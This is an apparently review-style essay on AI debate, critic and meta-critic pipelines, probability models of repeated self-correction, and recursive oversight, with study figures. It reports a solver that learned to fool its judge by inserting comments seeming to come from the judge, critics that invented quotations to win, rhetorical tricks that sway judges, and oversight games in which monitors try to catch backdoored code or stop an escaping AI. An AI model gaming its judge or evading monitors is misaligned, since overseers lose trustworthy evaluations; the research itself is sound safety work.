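Debate helped in three of the five pairings, with gains of about 7 to 16 points. This range uses a gain of 7.3 points for the first pairing, which was lower with a simpler judge prompt. Elasky and colleagues treat that figure as the more robust estimate. The gains came mainly from judges accepting fewer wrong answers, and the critics did not lead them to reject more right answers overall.

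In the other two pairings, which did not improve, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. How the critic compared with the judge mattered more than whether it was better at checking answers than at producing them, since all the models were.

The judges in those two pairings also tended to rely on the critic's claims, summarizing them instead of checking whether they were true. Claude Opus reviewed samples of correct verdicts and found that gpt-oss-20B had done its own checking in 82% of them under consultancy but only 31% under debate. For Qwen3-4B, the share fell from 67% to 53%. In the pairings that improved, judges checked for themselves in at least 91% of the debates. No person verified these ratings, but a reviewer that was equally strict in both formats would not produce a drop from 82% to 31%. Since both weaknesses occurred in the same two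 pairings, the experiment can't show which mattered more.

One of the programming transcripts shows how a judge can ignore a good objection. A program printed 4 for an input of zero, when the correct output was 1. The critic pointed out that the program failed on this input, but wrongly said it would print 0. The judge then drew up a table of test cases, wrongly stated that the code had a special rule for zero, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

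Rebuttals added no measurable benefit. Where debate helped, judges who saw only the critic's opening statement agreed with judges who saw the whole debate in 94% to 99% of cases. A single independent critique therefore gives most of the benefit without the extra rounds of debate, at least when the goal is to label answers.

Debate also helped less when the judge was stronger. When Qwen3.5-122B replaced the smaller Qwen judge, the gain fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. With both the stronger judge and the simpler prompt, the gain was 1.9 points, which could be due to chance. The gain shrank because consultancy scored higher, while debate scored about the same in every version. This fits the idea that critics help by making up for a weak judge, but five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

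Faulty answer keys can also make debate look harmful. In an earlier experiment by the same team on BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, judges accepted 90% of the programs labeled wrong after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. Elasky and colleagues traced this to unclear task descriptions and broken tests, which had caused reasonable programs to be labeled wrong. An automated review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. The team examined the benchmark because debate had done badly on it, but the review also found nine of ten faults that users had reported publicly.

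### People as judges

Two studies measured how people's answers changed. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were skeptical. The judges gave an answer, questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant over three rounds, and then answered again. Both debaters and consultants could cite reference sources. There were 448 sessions with debaters and 448 with a consultant.

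In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose less familiar subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and 3D-printed organs. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both a true statement and a plausible false one, in three turns of up to 100 words. Each participant judged only one claim. The five experiments had 507 participants, including 92 in the main debate group and 80 in the consultancy group.

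The table below, calculated from the published results, shows the share of all judgments that changed in each direction, along with the harm and recovery rates.

| Study and protocol | Accuracy before and after | Moved from right to wrong | Moved from wrong to right | Harm rate | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, debate | 63.2% → 70.1% | 9.6% | 16.5% | 15% | 45% |
| COVID-19, consultancy | 61.4% → 60.0% | 19.0% | 17.6% | 31% | 46% |
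| Technology, debate | 41.3% → 57.6% | 4.3% | 20.7% | 11% | 35% |
| Technology, consultancy | 51.3% → 48.8% | 22.5% | 20.0% | 44% | 41% |

Debate did better than consultancy because it turned far fewer right judgments into wrong ones, though it did not correct a larger share of wrong judgments. Among people with mainstream views in the COVID-19 study, 8.6% of debate sessions and 22.9% of consultancy sessions moved a judge from right to wrong. Among skeptics, the difference was smaller and could be due to chance.

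The debate figures in the technology study are based on small numbers, since only four people moved from right to wrong. Two other groups in that study read the same kind of debate before discussing it. Across all three groups, 25 of the 157 people who had been right became wrong (16%), and 58 of the 167 who had been wrong became right (35%). The 16% harm rate is close to the one in the COVID-19 study.

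Consultancy did more damage largely because consultants defended the wrong answer about half the time. In 140 of the COVID-19 sessions, a judge who was initially right heard a consultant argue for the wrong answer, and 51% of those judges switched to it. In debates, judges who were initially right also heard a case for the wrong answer, but only 15% switched, presumably because the other debater rebutted it.

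When the consultant was right, however, it corrected 75% of the judges who had started out wrong, compared with 45% for debates. Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that judges were right 84% of the time after hearing a consultant that was right, 37% after hearing one that was wrong, and 70% after a debate. If people reacted the same way whatever the mix of consultants, a consultant would beat a debate once it was right more than about 70% of the time. Debate's advantage in these studies therefore depends on the consultant being unreliable. Comparing debate with an unreliable consultant is a sensible test for a safety method, but a poor guide to how debate compares with a consultant that is usually right.

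### Models as judges

Carro and colleagues also gave the technology debates to AI judges. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be due to chance, and Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Three other large models changed little. It is fairer to call these results mixed than to summarize them as the paper's title does, by saying that weaker models do not correct their judgments.

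The comparison with people is also uneven. The larger models had probably learned most of the facts in training, so they had few errors to correct and many right answers that they could change to wrong ones. Carro and colleagues tried to balance this by instructing some models to hold a false belief about the topic and others a true one. Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved from 50.3% to 60.1%, but Claude Sonnet 4 still did not improve. A model instructed this way may be following its instructions rather than revising a belief.

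AI judges did better in the COVID-19 study. Rahman and colleagues gave models the backgrounds and beliefs of different kinds of people. With debate, these judges were 78.5% accurate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. These conflicting results suggest that the choice of model and topic matters more than whether the judge is a human or an AI.

### False statements and wrong verdicts

In both human studies, one debater in every debate had to defend a false claim, so the design guaranteed false statements. The studies therefore measure only how well judges cope with false statements, not how often debaters make them.

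The critics in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues could choose whether to object, so their false alarms can be counted. These rates are calculated from the published counts.

| Critic | Task | False-alarm rate | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Puzzles | 1% | 78% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Puzzles | 3% | 49% | 92% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Programming | 4% | 47% | 83% |
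| Qwen3.5-122B | Programming | 5% | 73% | 85% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 16% | 63% | 67% |

The critics invented some objections to right answers, especially about code, but judges did not reject right answers more often. Elasky and colleagues' statement that the critics helped without inducing invented objections therefore holds only for the judges' verdicts. One critic traced a correct program, left out a line that updates a counter, and concluded that the program would print −1 instead of 3. When the proposer pointed out the omitted line, the critic repeated the faulty trace. Elasky and colleagues suggest that it is easy to make a false account of code plausible to a judge that can't run the code, while a false rule for a puzzle soon conflicts with the examples.

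The table counts only objections to right answers. It leaves out false details in justified objections, such as the critic's claim that the faulty program would print 0 instead of 4.

Judges can also reach the wrong verdict when both debaters are right. In another programming task, the proposer and critic both correctly said that a program worked, but the judge rejected it over a bug that the code explicitly guards against.

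Debaters can mislead a judge even without stating false facts. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read one AI debate about a detective story and name the culprit. The researchers told the debaters not to invent facts. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as extra length, needless jargon or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, with an uncertainty range of 2.9 to 14.2. Only 30% of the judges could say afterwards which side had used a trick.

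Ordinary debates may be less misleading than the ones Liu and colleagues tested, because they kept a manipulated debate only if it swayed at least one of six AI judges toward the manipulated side and none away from it. In the same study, people were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the two speaking orders used different stories, and there were only four stories in total, so the stories may account for some of the difference.

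Training can make critics say more false things. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge, as its reward. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting comments that seemed to come from the judge. When the same model also trained as an opposing critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it.

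The critic earned its reward by convincing the judge that the solver was wrong. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did, even when its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions. It pointed out steps the solver had skipped, but it also nitpicked the wording of the problems.

When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by restricting its reasoning, the critic routinely made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and the judge often believed it. Even so, the solver became more accurate with this critic than with none. Letting the solver reply improved the results further, so rebuttals may help more in training than they did in the tests by Elasky and colleagues. Kenton and colleagues base their description of the critic's false claims on a partly automated reading of the transcripts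 and do not report how often these claims occurred.

These results also depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critiques grew longer and the critic won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will usually teach models to exploit the judge unless something restrains the debaters. However, the word limit can leave the critic too little room to explain a subtle error.

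## A mathematical model of repeated correction

Most of the experiments described so far measure one round of correction. Developers often run several, as Huang and Yang did in their olympiad pipeline, and every round can repair wrong answers and damage right ones. A simple probability model predicts how accuracy changes over repeated rounds if the rates of repair and damage stay the same.

### Two states and two rates

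The model treats each answer as either correct or wrong. In each round, a correct answer breaks with probability *h*, the harm rate, and a wrong one recovers with probability *r*, the recovery rate. If a share *p* of the answers is correct now, then *p*(1 − *h*) stay correct and (1 − *p*)*r* join them:

next accuracy = *p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)*r*.

This is a two-state Markov chain, which means that the chance of the next change depends only on the answer's current state.

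Accuracy stops changing when damage and repair balance, so that *ph* = (1 − *p*)*r*. Solving for *p* gives the limit:

*L* = *r* / (*r* + *h*).

Subtracting *L* from both sides of the first formula gives the speed of approach:

next accuracy − *L* = (1 − *h* − *r*)(*p* − *L*).

If *h* is 5% and *r* is 40%, the limit is about 88.9%, and each round closes 45% of the remaining gap.

| After round | Starting at 60% | Starting at 90% |
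|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.0% | 89.5% |
| 2 | 80.2% | 89.2% |
| 3 | 84.1% | 89.1% |
| 5 | 87.4% | 88.9% |

The starting accuracy affects how far accuracy moves but not the limit it approaches. Correction raises accuracy that starts below the limit and lowers accuracy that starts above it. Liu and Meng's *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* turns this into a stopping rule, under which revision continues only while *r*/*h* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*).

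Extra rounds can't raise the limit, which depends only on the ratio of *r* to *h*. Halving the harm rate to 2.5% would raise it to 94.1%, and so would doubling the recovery rate to 80%. But changing one rate alone is hard. *Confidence v.s. Critique* found that prompts and examples that made language models better at fixing wrong answers could make them worse at keeping right ones, and vice versa.

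Accuracy can also stay steady while many correct answers break. Over five rounds, about 23% of the initially correct answers (1 − 0.95⁵) break at least once. Later rounds repair many of these, so only about 11% of the initially correct answers are wrong after the fifth round. Even when accuracy has reached its limit, each round breaks about 4.4% of all answers and repairs the same number.

### How well the model fits

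*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the formula on eight language models and eight datasets, but covered only some of the 64 combinations. The paper estimated both rates from a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predicted and measured curves were close, but the paper compares them only visually and reports no average error.

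They also tested whether starting accuracy affects final accuracy by giving Llama 3 8B sets of answers of which 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% were correct. Accuracy moved toward the same final value each time. When they prevented any change to correct answers, which makes *h* zero, accuracy moved toward 100%. When they asked "Are you sure?", accuracy on grade-school math problems fell toward a limit below its starting value. All three results agree with the formula.

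However, the design favored the two-state model, because in each round the language model received only its latest answer, with no record of earlier rounds. Yang and colleagues also mostly repeated the question without requesting a critique. Their results are therefore weaker evidence about systems in which a critic writes objections and the writer responds to them.

*MarkovScale* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same model to language models that rethink mathematics problems over many rounds. For a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, the predicted limits differed from the measured final accuracies by an average of 2.88 percentage points across five benchmarks. The error was at most 0.1 points on three of them, so it must have averaged about 7 points on the other two. Two of the five benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so one answer changes the accuracy by 3.3 points.

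The three near-perfect matches may be partly automatic. Wang and colleagues define the limit using rates observed during the repeated rounds. If they took those rates from the same runs whose accuracy they predicted, the predicted and measured accuracies would have to be similar. An answer can't break twice without a repair in between, so the numbers of breaks and repairs are nearly equal over a long run. The ratio *r*/(*r* + *h*) must then be close to the run's average accuracy, whether or not the process is a Markov chain.

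The system uses the limit to decide when to leave an answer alone, and it has a second rule for stopping early. Without these two rules, accuracy on the grade-school problems fell from 93.9% to 88.4%. But the system also has a separate verifier that scores the answers, so the two-state model may not be the only reason for the higher accuracy.

### Many rounds and a vote

In *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) draw an optimistic conclusion from the same mathematics. If repair is even slightly more likely than damage on a given question, the chance that a run is right approaches a limit above 50%. After enough rounds, most independent runs will have the right answer, and a majority vote will find it. For example, with *r* at 6% and *h* at 4%, a single run is eventually right 60% of the time, but the majority of 101 independent runs is right about 98% of the time.

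Liu and colleagues tested this on 60 problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. A small open model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, got nine wrong even when its answers were chosen by a vote over 128 separate attempts. For each of these nine, they ran 64 chains of checking and rewriting, then took a vote over the answers from the last ten rounds.

| Problem | Correct on a single attempt | Correct in the last ten rounds | Result of the vote |
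|---|---|---|---|
| Side of a hexagon | 18.1% | 80.2% | Right |
| Circles in a triangle | 6.3% | 65.3% | Right |
| Sequence of fractions | 7.5% | 40.2% | Right |
| Distances in a pentagon | 0% | 25.2% | Right |
| Lines across a disk | 7.5% | 20.0% | Right |
| Function with two minima | 3.8% | 6.3% | Wrong |
| Rectangles in a 12-sided polygon | 0.6% | 0.2% | Wrong |
| Sums of cubes | 0.6% | 0% | Wrong |
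| Intersecting graphs | 0% | 0% | Wrong |

The vote succeeded on three problems where most of the answers were still wrong. If 20% is close to the limit for the disk problem, damage was about four times as likely as repair. The vote was right anyway because the correct answers all agreed, while the wrong ones were scattered over many values. A vote would fail if most runs made the same mistake, and adding runs would not help.

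The procedure also takes a lot of computation. The pentagon problem took 80 rounds and about 10 million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. The scores cover only final answers. In one published transcript for the pentagon problem, the revised solution gives the correct answer but also contains the claim that the arrangement needed to reach it is impossible.

Still, Huang and Yang's pipeline solved only two of the nine problems with the same small model. The pipeline uses the model's own checks to decide when to stop, and these were so unreliable that it abandoned some runs early and accepted wrong answers in others. Ignoring the checks and continuing to revise worked better.

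Voting explains only part of the benefit. Across all 60 problems, the average accuracy of a single run also rose, from 82.8% to 89.3% on the 2024 problems and from 74.4% to 83.4% on the 2025 ones. This average would not rise if each revision were just a new attempt with the same chance of success as the first.

Other language models seem to revise this way. In *Reflection or Re-Generation*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) had five models answer 709 multiple-choice mathematics questions and then reconsider. Four models' second answers were not significantly better or worse than independent new attempts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were slightly worse. People who did the same task improved from 83% to 88% on average. Liu and colleagues' system wrote a separate check before each revision, which may be why it gained more, but the problems and models also differed.

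### Filtering one critic's reports with another

A meta-critic that checks each report before anyone acts on it can also reduce damage. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 answers were wrong, and the critic made 40 true reports and, on average, 47.5 false ones. Suppose a meta-critic passes 90% of the true reports and 20% of the false ones. That leaves 36 true reports and 9.5 false ones, so precision rises from 46% to 79%, while recall falls from 80% to 72%.

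This calculation assumes that the meta-critic can recognize the first critic's mistakes. Suppose instead that it shares some of them and passes the resulting false reports as readily as true ones.

| Mistakes that the meta-critic shares | True reports left | False reports left | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 9.5 | 79% | 72% |
| Half | 36 | 26.1 | 58% | 72% |
| All | 36 | 42.8 | 46% | 72% |

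If the two critics share all their mistakes, the system loses four true reports, and its precision is no better than without the meta-critic.

The effect of a meta-critic on repeated correction also depends on how many of the critic's mistakes it shares. Suppose the writer acts on every report, only false reports lead to damage, and only true ones lead to repairs. A meta-critic that shares no mistakes would then cut *h* from 5% to 1% and *r* from 40% to 36%, raising the limit on accuracy from 88.9% to 97.3%. One that shares all of them would also cut *r* to 36% but would cut *h* only to 4.5%, so the limit would stay at 88.9% and accuracy would approach it more slowly.

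Knowing a meta-critic's overall accuracy is therefore not enough. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that developers should measure how often a checker repeats an error when the system it checks has made one, and how often it interferes with correct output. A test built from other critics' false reports could show a 20% pass rate even if the rate for this critic's false reports were much higher.

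Two copies of one language model seem likely to share mistakes, but they may not share all of them. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) describes models that reliably fix an error attributed to someone else but leave the same error in their own output. A copy that receives a report as another critic's work might therefore reject a false claim that the copy that wrote it would let stand. This would not help with mistakes caused by something neither copy knows.

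### Where the assumptions fail

The two-state model assumes that the rates are constant. Yang and colleagues found them nearly constant over several rounds for Llama 3 8B, but other language models correct a smaller share of their remaining errors in later rounds. In Li's experiment in which models revised only their wrong answers, DeepSeek-Chat repaired 20% of its errors in the first round and then stopped improving. At a constant rate, it would have repaired 49% after three rounds. GPT-3.5 kept improving and reached 68%.

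*RefineBench* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning became 69.7% shorter after the first turn and included less checking. The model also had trouble keeping its correct answers. If a model corrects errors at a lower rate in later rounds, but the rate at which it introduces them doesn't fall, predictions of accuracy based on the first round will be too high.

The rates also depend on what is in the language model's prompt. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) had Llama 3.2 revise 357 programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them when the prompt contained only the task and the program, and 100 when the prompt also contained material written by another model. If each round adds more text to the prompt, later rounds could do more damage than the first, and the prediction would again be too optimistic.

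The two-state model is wrong in a different way when some wrong answers are harder to repair than others. Suppose that half of the wrong answers have an 80% chance of repair in each round, the other half cannot be repaired, and no right answers become wrong. The first round repairs 40% of the wrong answers, so the model predicts that five rounds will repair 92%. They actually repair about 50%, because the other half cannot be repaired.

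Programming experiments show this pattern. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* tracked GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 over ten attempts to repair programs. A failed program was 36 times more likely to be fixed if another first attempt at the same task had passed than if all of them had failed. About 38% of the programs that were never fixed stayed exactly the same for all ten attempts. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) found that models often fixed syntax errors and crashes quickly, while logic errors persisted.

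*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* also reports that 53% of the total improvement came in the first attempt. This alone is not evidence against constant rates, because in the worked example with constant rates, 45% of the eventual gain comes in the first round.

Correct answers also differ in how likely a critic is to break them. If a critic objects to the same 5% of correct answers every time, five rounds will break 5% of them at least once, rather than the 23% the two-state model predicts. Unequal difficulty therefore usually makes the model overestimate how much accuracy will rise or fall.

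Average rates can also give wrong predictions when the mix of questions changes. Reitich tested two successive corrections on synthetic mathematics problems, using rates from two sets of problems to predict accuracy on a third. Predictions from a single average across all problem types were 10.7 points too high for the most complex arithmetic, 12.1 points too high for pairs of equations, and 4 to 7 points too low for simpler arithmetic. Using separate rates for each type reduced the two largest errors to 6.2 and 1.7 points. Some of the remaining error may be due to chance, because there were only 100 problems of each type.

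Predictions that assume earlier rounds don't matter can be too optimistic or too pessimistic. A language model that sees its previous attempts may repeat them. In *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, showing the full history did not raise the recovery rate, and it lowered performance by 7.5 points on the hardest benchmark. About 49% of unrecovered programs never changed when the history was shown, compared with 38% without it. A prediction based on a first round, when there is no history to repeat, would then be too optimistic. It would be too pessimistic when a critic fixes one of two mistakes in an answer, because the answer still counts as wrong but is now closer to being right.

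When checks share errors, a model that treats their errors as independent overstates the benefit of votes, filters and repeated checks. If each check independently missed a certain flaw 30% of the time, 16 checks would all miss it about once in 230 million cases. Yet in the test of Nvidia's olympiad system on 300 proofs, a proof with a false conclusion passed all 16 checks.

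## Experiments with critics that check other critics

A meta-critic can be wrong too, so a developer might add a critic to check the meta-critic, and another above that. In recursive oversight, each layer checks the one below it and people check only the top layer. This could let people supervise work they can't evaluate directly, if judging a critique is easier than writing one and each further level is easier still.

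The idea comes from recursive reward modeling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). In this method, people train one AI agent with their feedback, and that agent then helps them evaluate a more capable one. Leike and colleagues left open whether each agent's mistakes would lead to larger ones in the next, or whether the process could correct itself.

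### People who critique people

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. They recruited 32 people with bachelor's degrees, most of whom had worked full-time labeling data, and used 64 multiple-choice questions for each of five tasks.

1. Two people answer a question and explain their reasoning.
2. A first-level critic compares the two answers, then gives an answer.
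3. A second-level critic reads both answers and two first-level critiques, then gives an answer.
4. A third-level critic reads all of this and two second-level critiques, then gives an answer.

The table shows how often the answers at each level were right.

| Task | Unaided | First-level critic | Second-level critic | Third-level critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 93.8% |
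| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 67.2% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | not run |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | not run |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | not run |

Accuracy rose at every level of critique, and the higher levels did not take more time in most tasks. In mathematics, third-level critics spent about 14 minutes on a question, roughly as long as people who answered it from scratch.

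But each level also takes more work. A third-level verdict requires seven pieces of work: two answers, two first-level critiques, two second-level critiques and the verdict itself. Wen and colleagues compared the third-level critic with majority votes that used the same amount of work. In mathematics, a vote among seven unaided answers was right 85.9% of the time, well below the third-level critic's 93.8%. A vote among three second-level critics was right 91.2% of the time, a gap of less than two questions.

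In the same comparison at five pieces of work, across all five tasks, votes among first-level critics beat votes among unaided answers by about 3 points on average. A second-level verdict added another 1.6 points, or one question in 64. The experiment gives fair evidence that judging answers is easier than producing them, and weaker evidence that the advantage continues at higher levels.

The multiple-choice format also limits the result. Every critic saw the original question and could answer it for itself, and the score depended only on the option chosen. A critic could therefore pick the right option while making false statements about the critiques it was checking, just as a proof verifier can reject a flawed proof for a false reason.

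### People who judge a model's critiques

Recursive oversight is meant for cases where models handle the lower layers and a person judges the top one. Wen and colleagues tested this with two Qwen2.5 models (7 billion and 72 billion parameters) on questions too hard for most of the human participants. Each model answered the questions and critiqued its own work, and a participant judged the last layer. The table shows the participants' accuracy.

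| Questions and model | Unaided | Judging answers | Judging critiques | Judging second-level critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, 7B | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, 72B | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

In three of the four conditions, accuracy rose for two levels and fell at the third. In the fourth, it fell at the second level and rose at the third. None of the changes at the second and third levels was larger than five questions out of 64. Across all four conditions, participants were right 62.1% of the time when judging answers, 64.5% when judging critiques and 64.1% when judging second-level critiques. Most of the improvement came from seeing the model's answers, and the data can't show whether further levels help or hurt.

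In 10 of the 12 comparisons, the participants were right more often than the model output they were judging, by up to 8.6 points, so they did not simply copy the model. But Wen and colleagues had removed the questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. When a model always gets a question wrong, its critiques are likely to repeat the mistake, so the test left out the hardest cases for recursive oversight.

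Participants also became more confident after seeing the model's work, but such confidence can be misplaced. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues report that people grew more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Layers of critiques that all support the same mistake could similarly reassure a person at the top of a stack of critics.

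### Models that judge models

When models served as the critics at every level, Wen and colleagues found that they struggled to beat the accuracy of the first answers. There were some gains on harder questions. On MATH competition problems, Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy rose from 31.7% to 34.6%, 35.2% and 35.9% over successive levels. On graduate-level science questions, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy rose from 19.7% to 24.4%, then slipped to 22.6% at both higher levels. Part of each model's first gain may be an artifact, because the researchers chose the hard questions by how often the first answers had been wrong.

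The next table helps explain the weak results. It shows how often a critic ended with the right answer, depending on whether the two answers or critiques it compared were right.

| Model and level | Both right | One right, one wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, first level | 64.3% | 42.3% | 13.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B, second level | 89.8% | 46.5% | 4.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, third level | 92.8% | 51.1% | 2.7% |
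| Qwen2.5 14B, first level | 98.4% | 55.5% | 1.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, second level | 97.1% | 55.7% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, third level | 98.9% | 52.3% | 1.3% |

The critics did little better than chance when their inputs disagreed. Higher-level critics almost never reached the right answer when both inputs were wrong, so errors shared by both inputs almost always carried through to the next level. First-level Gemma critics also introduced errors, giving a wrong answer in more than a third of the cases where both inputs were right.

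These are small models from 2024, and newer ones may judge critiques much better. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026), eight models wrote 352 mathematics questions, answered one another's questions and criticized the answers. Critics had to point to something specific, such as a counterexample or a faulty step. After an optional debate, a panel of other models ruled on each criticism, and people with advanced degrees decided cases where the panel was not unanimous.

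When Marro and colleagues replaced the human judges with a single model, the final ranking of the eight models hardly changed. Even GPT-3.5, by far the weakest model at answering the questions, mostly agreed with the human judges. They also used GPT-5.4 in place of an answer key. It agreed with 88% to 96% of the critiques, depending on which model had written them, although the models' own answers were right from 16% to 99% of the time.

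This is stronger evidence than Wen's model-only results that judging a specific complaint is easier than solving the problem. However, a ranking can stay stable even when many rulings are wrong, and any mistake that GPT-5.4 shared with a critic counted as agreement. Mathematics also suits the method unusually well, because a judge can often check one step without understanding the whole solution.

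### Calculating the success of longer chains

Nobody in these experiments was trying to deceive the layer above. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied overseers facing an opponent, using four games:

- In Mafia, villagers try to identify a hidden enemy among them through discussion.
- In Debate, a judge decides between two opposing debaters.
- In Backdoor Code, an overseer looks for hidden behavior that another model has inserted into a program.
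- In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping, while a third model narrates the story.

Engels and colleagues paired models of different strengths and gave each one an Elo rating, as in chess, for each role in a game. If the opponent's rating is *d* points higher than the overseer's, then

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)).

An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins about one game in 11. The researchers then related these ratings to each model's general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers.

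In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step. Using more steps makes the capability gap at each step smaller but adds more opportunities to fail.

For example, suppose a game favors the overseer by 400 points when both sides have equal general ability, and ratings in the game rise one for one with general ability. Suppose also that the final system is 400 points more capable than the first overseer. With one step, the two sides are evenly matched and oversight succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps, the overseer has a 200-point lead in each and wins 76% of the time, so both steps succeed 58% of the time. The chance that every step succeeds is 56% with three steps and 52% with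 four.

Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for their own games. With a 400-point gap in general ability, the estimated success rates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The Debate figure is barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing. Success rates generally fell further as the gap grew.

These figures are calculated from the results of single games, and nobody ran the chains. They assume that a model becomes fully trustworthy once its overseer has won, that the trends in the ratings continue for stronger models, and that one step's result doesn't affect the next. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that if real steps do affect each other, errors could compound or shrink. A win rate also doesn't separate misses from false alarms, so the study provides little evidence about how many false claims each layer would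 add.

Shared failures can help or hurt, depending on the design. If two steps must both succeed and each fails 24% of the time, both succeed 58% of the time when their failures are independent, but 76% of the time when they always fail together. In a stack of critics that all examine the same work, shared misses only hurt, because an error escapes when every critic misses it. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) covers 522 sessions of a working system with stacked critics. Its estimate of how many errors escape assumes that the layers fail independently.

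### How often models share mistakes

That assumption is doubtful for language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

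Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Critics in a stack built from the best available models are therefore more likely to miss each other's mistakes. Some of the agreement may come from faulty answer keys, since two models that correctly answer a mislabeled question would count as sharing a mistake.

When one of these models judged another, it also marked wrong answers as right if it would have given the same answer. A meta-critic could approve a false complaint in the same way. In economic theory, *Theorist Toolbox* warns that a flawed lemma would go undetected if both the proposer and the verifier accepted it.

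Shared mistakes reduce the value of adding judges. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, they provide about as much independent evidence as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models had an average correlation of 0.39, so they were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, where independent errors would have produced almost none. Many of these were shared false alarms, since about half of the wrong labels on those items reported a contradiction that the answer key did not have. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts the value of a panel of ten judges at about 3.5, and reports that changing the model family, the prompt or the training seed did not eliminate shared errors.

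A vote can even be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote provided no way to tell which one. Shared mistakes only partly explain the result, because the vote also gave weaker models as much weight as the best one.

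### Does a different model make a better checker?

Models from different families still share fewer mistakes than copies of one model. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. Each verifier judged its own answers, answers from its own family and answers from other families. They measured the benefit of verification as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the solver's original accuracy. This is roughly the gain from having the solver try again until the verifier accepts an answer.

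Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time and a verifier wrongly rejects 10% of the right answers. If the verifier accepts 30% of the wrong answers, 82% of the answers it accepts are right, a gain of 22 percentage points. If it accepts 60% of the wrong answers, 69% are right, a gain of 9 points.

Gains were largest when a model checked answers from another model family and smallest when it checked its own. The more a verifier's own solutions resembled the solver's, the more wrong answers it accepted. Stronger models were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, although they were better at checking other families.

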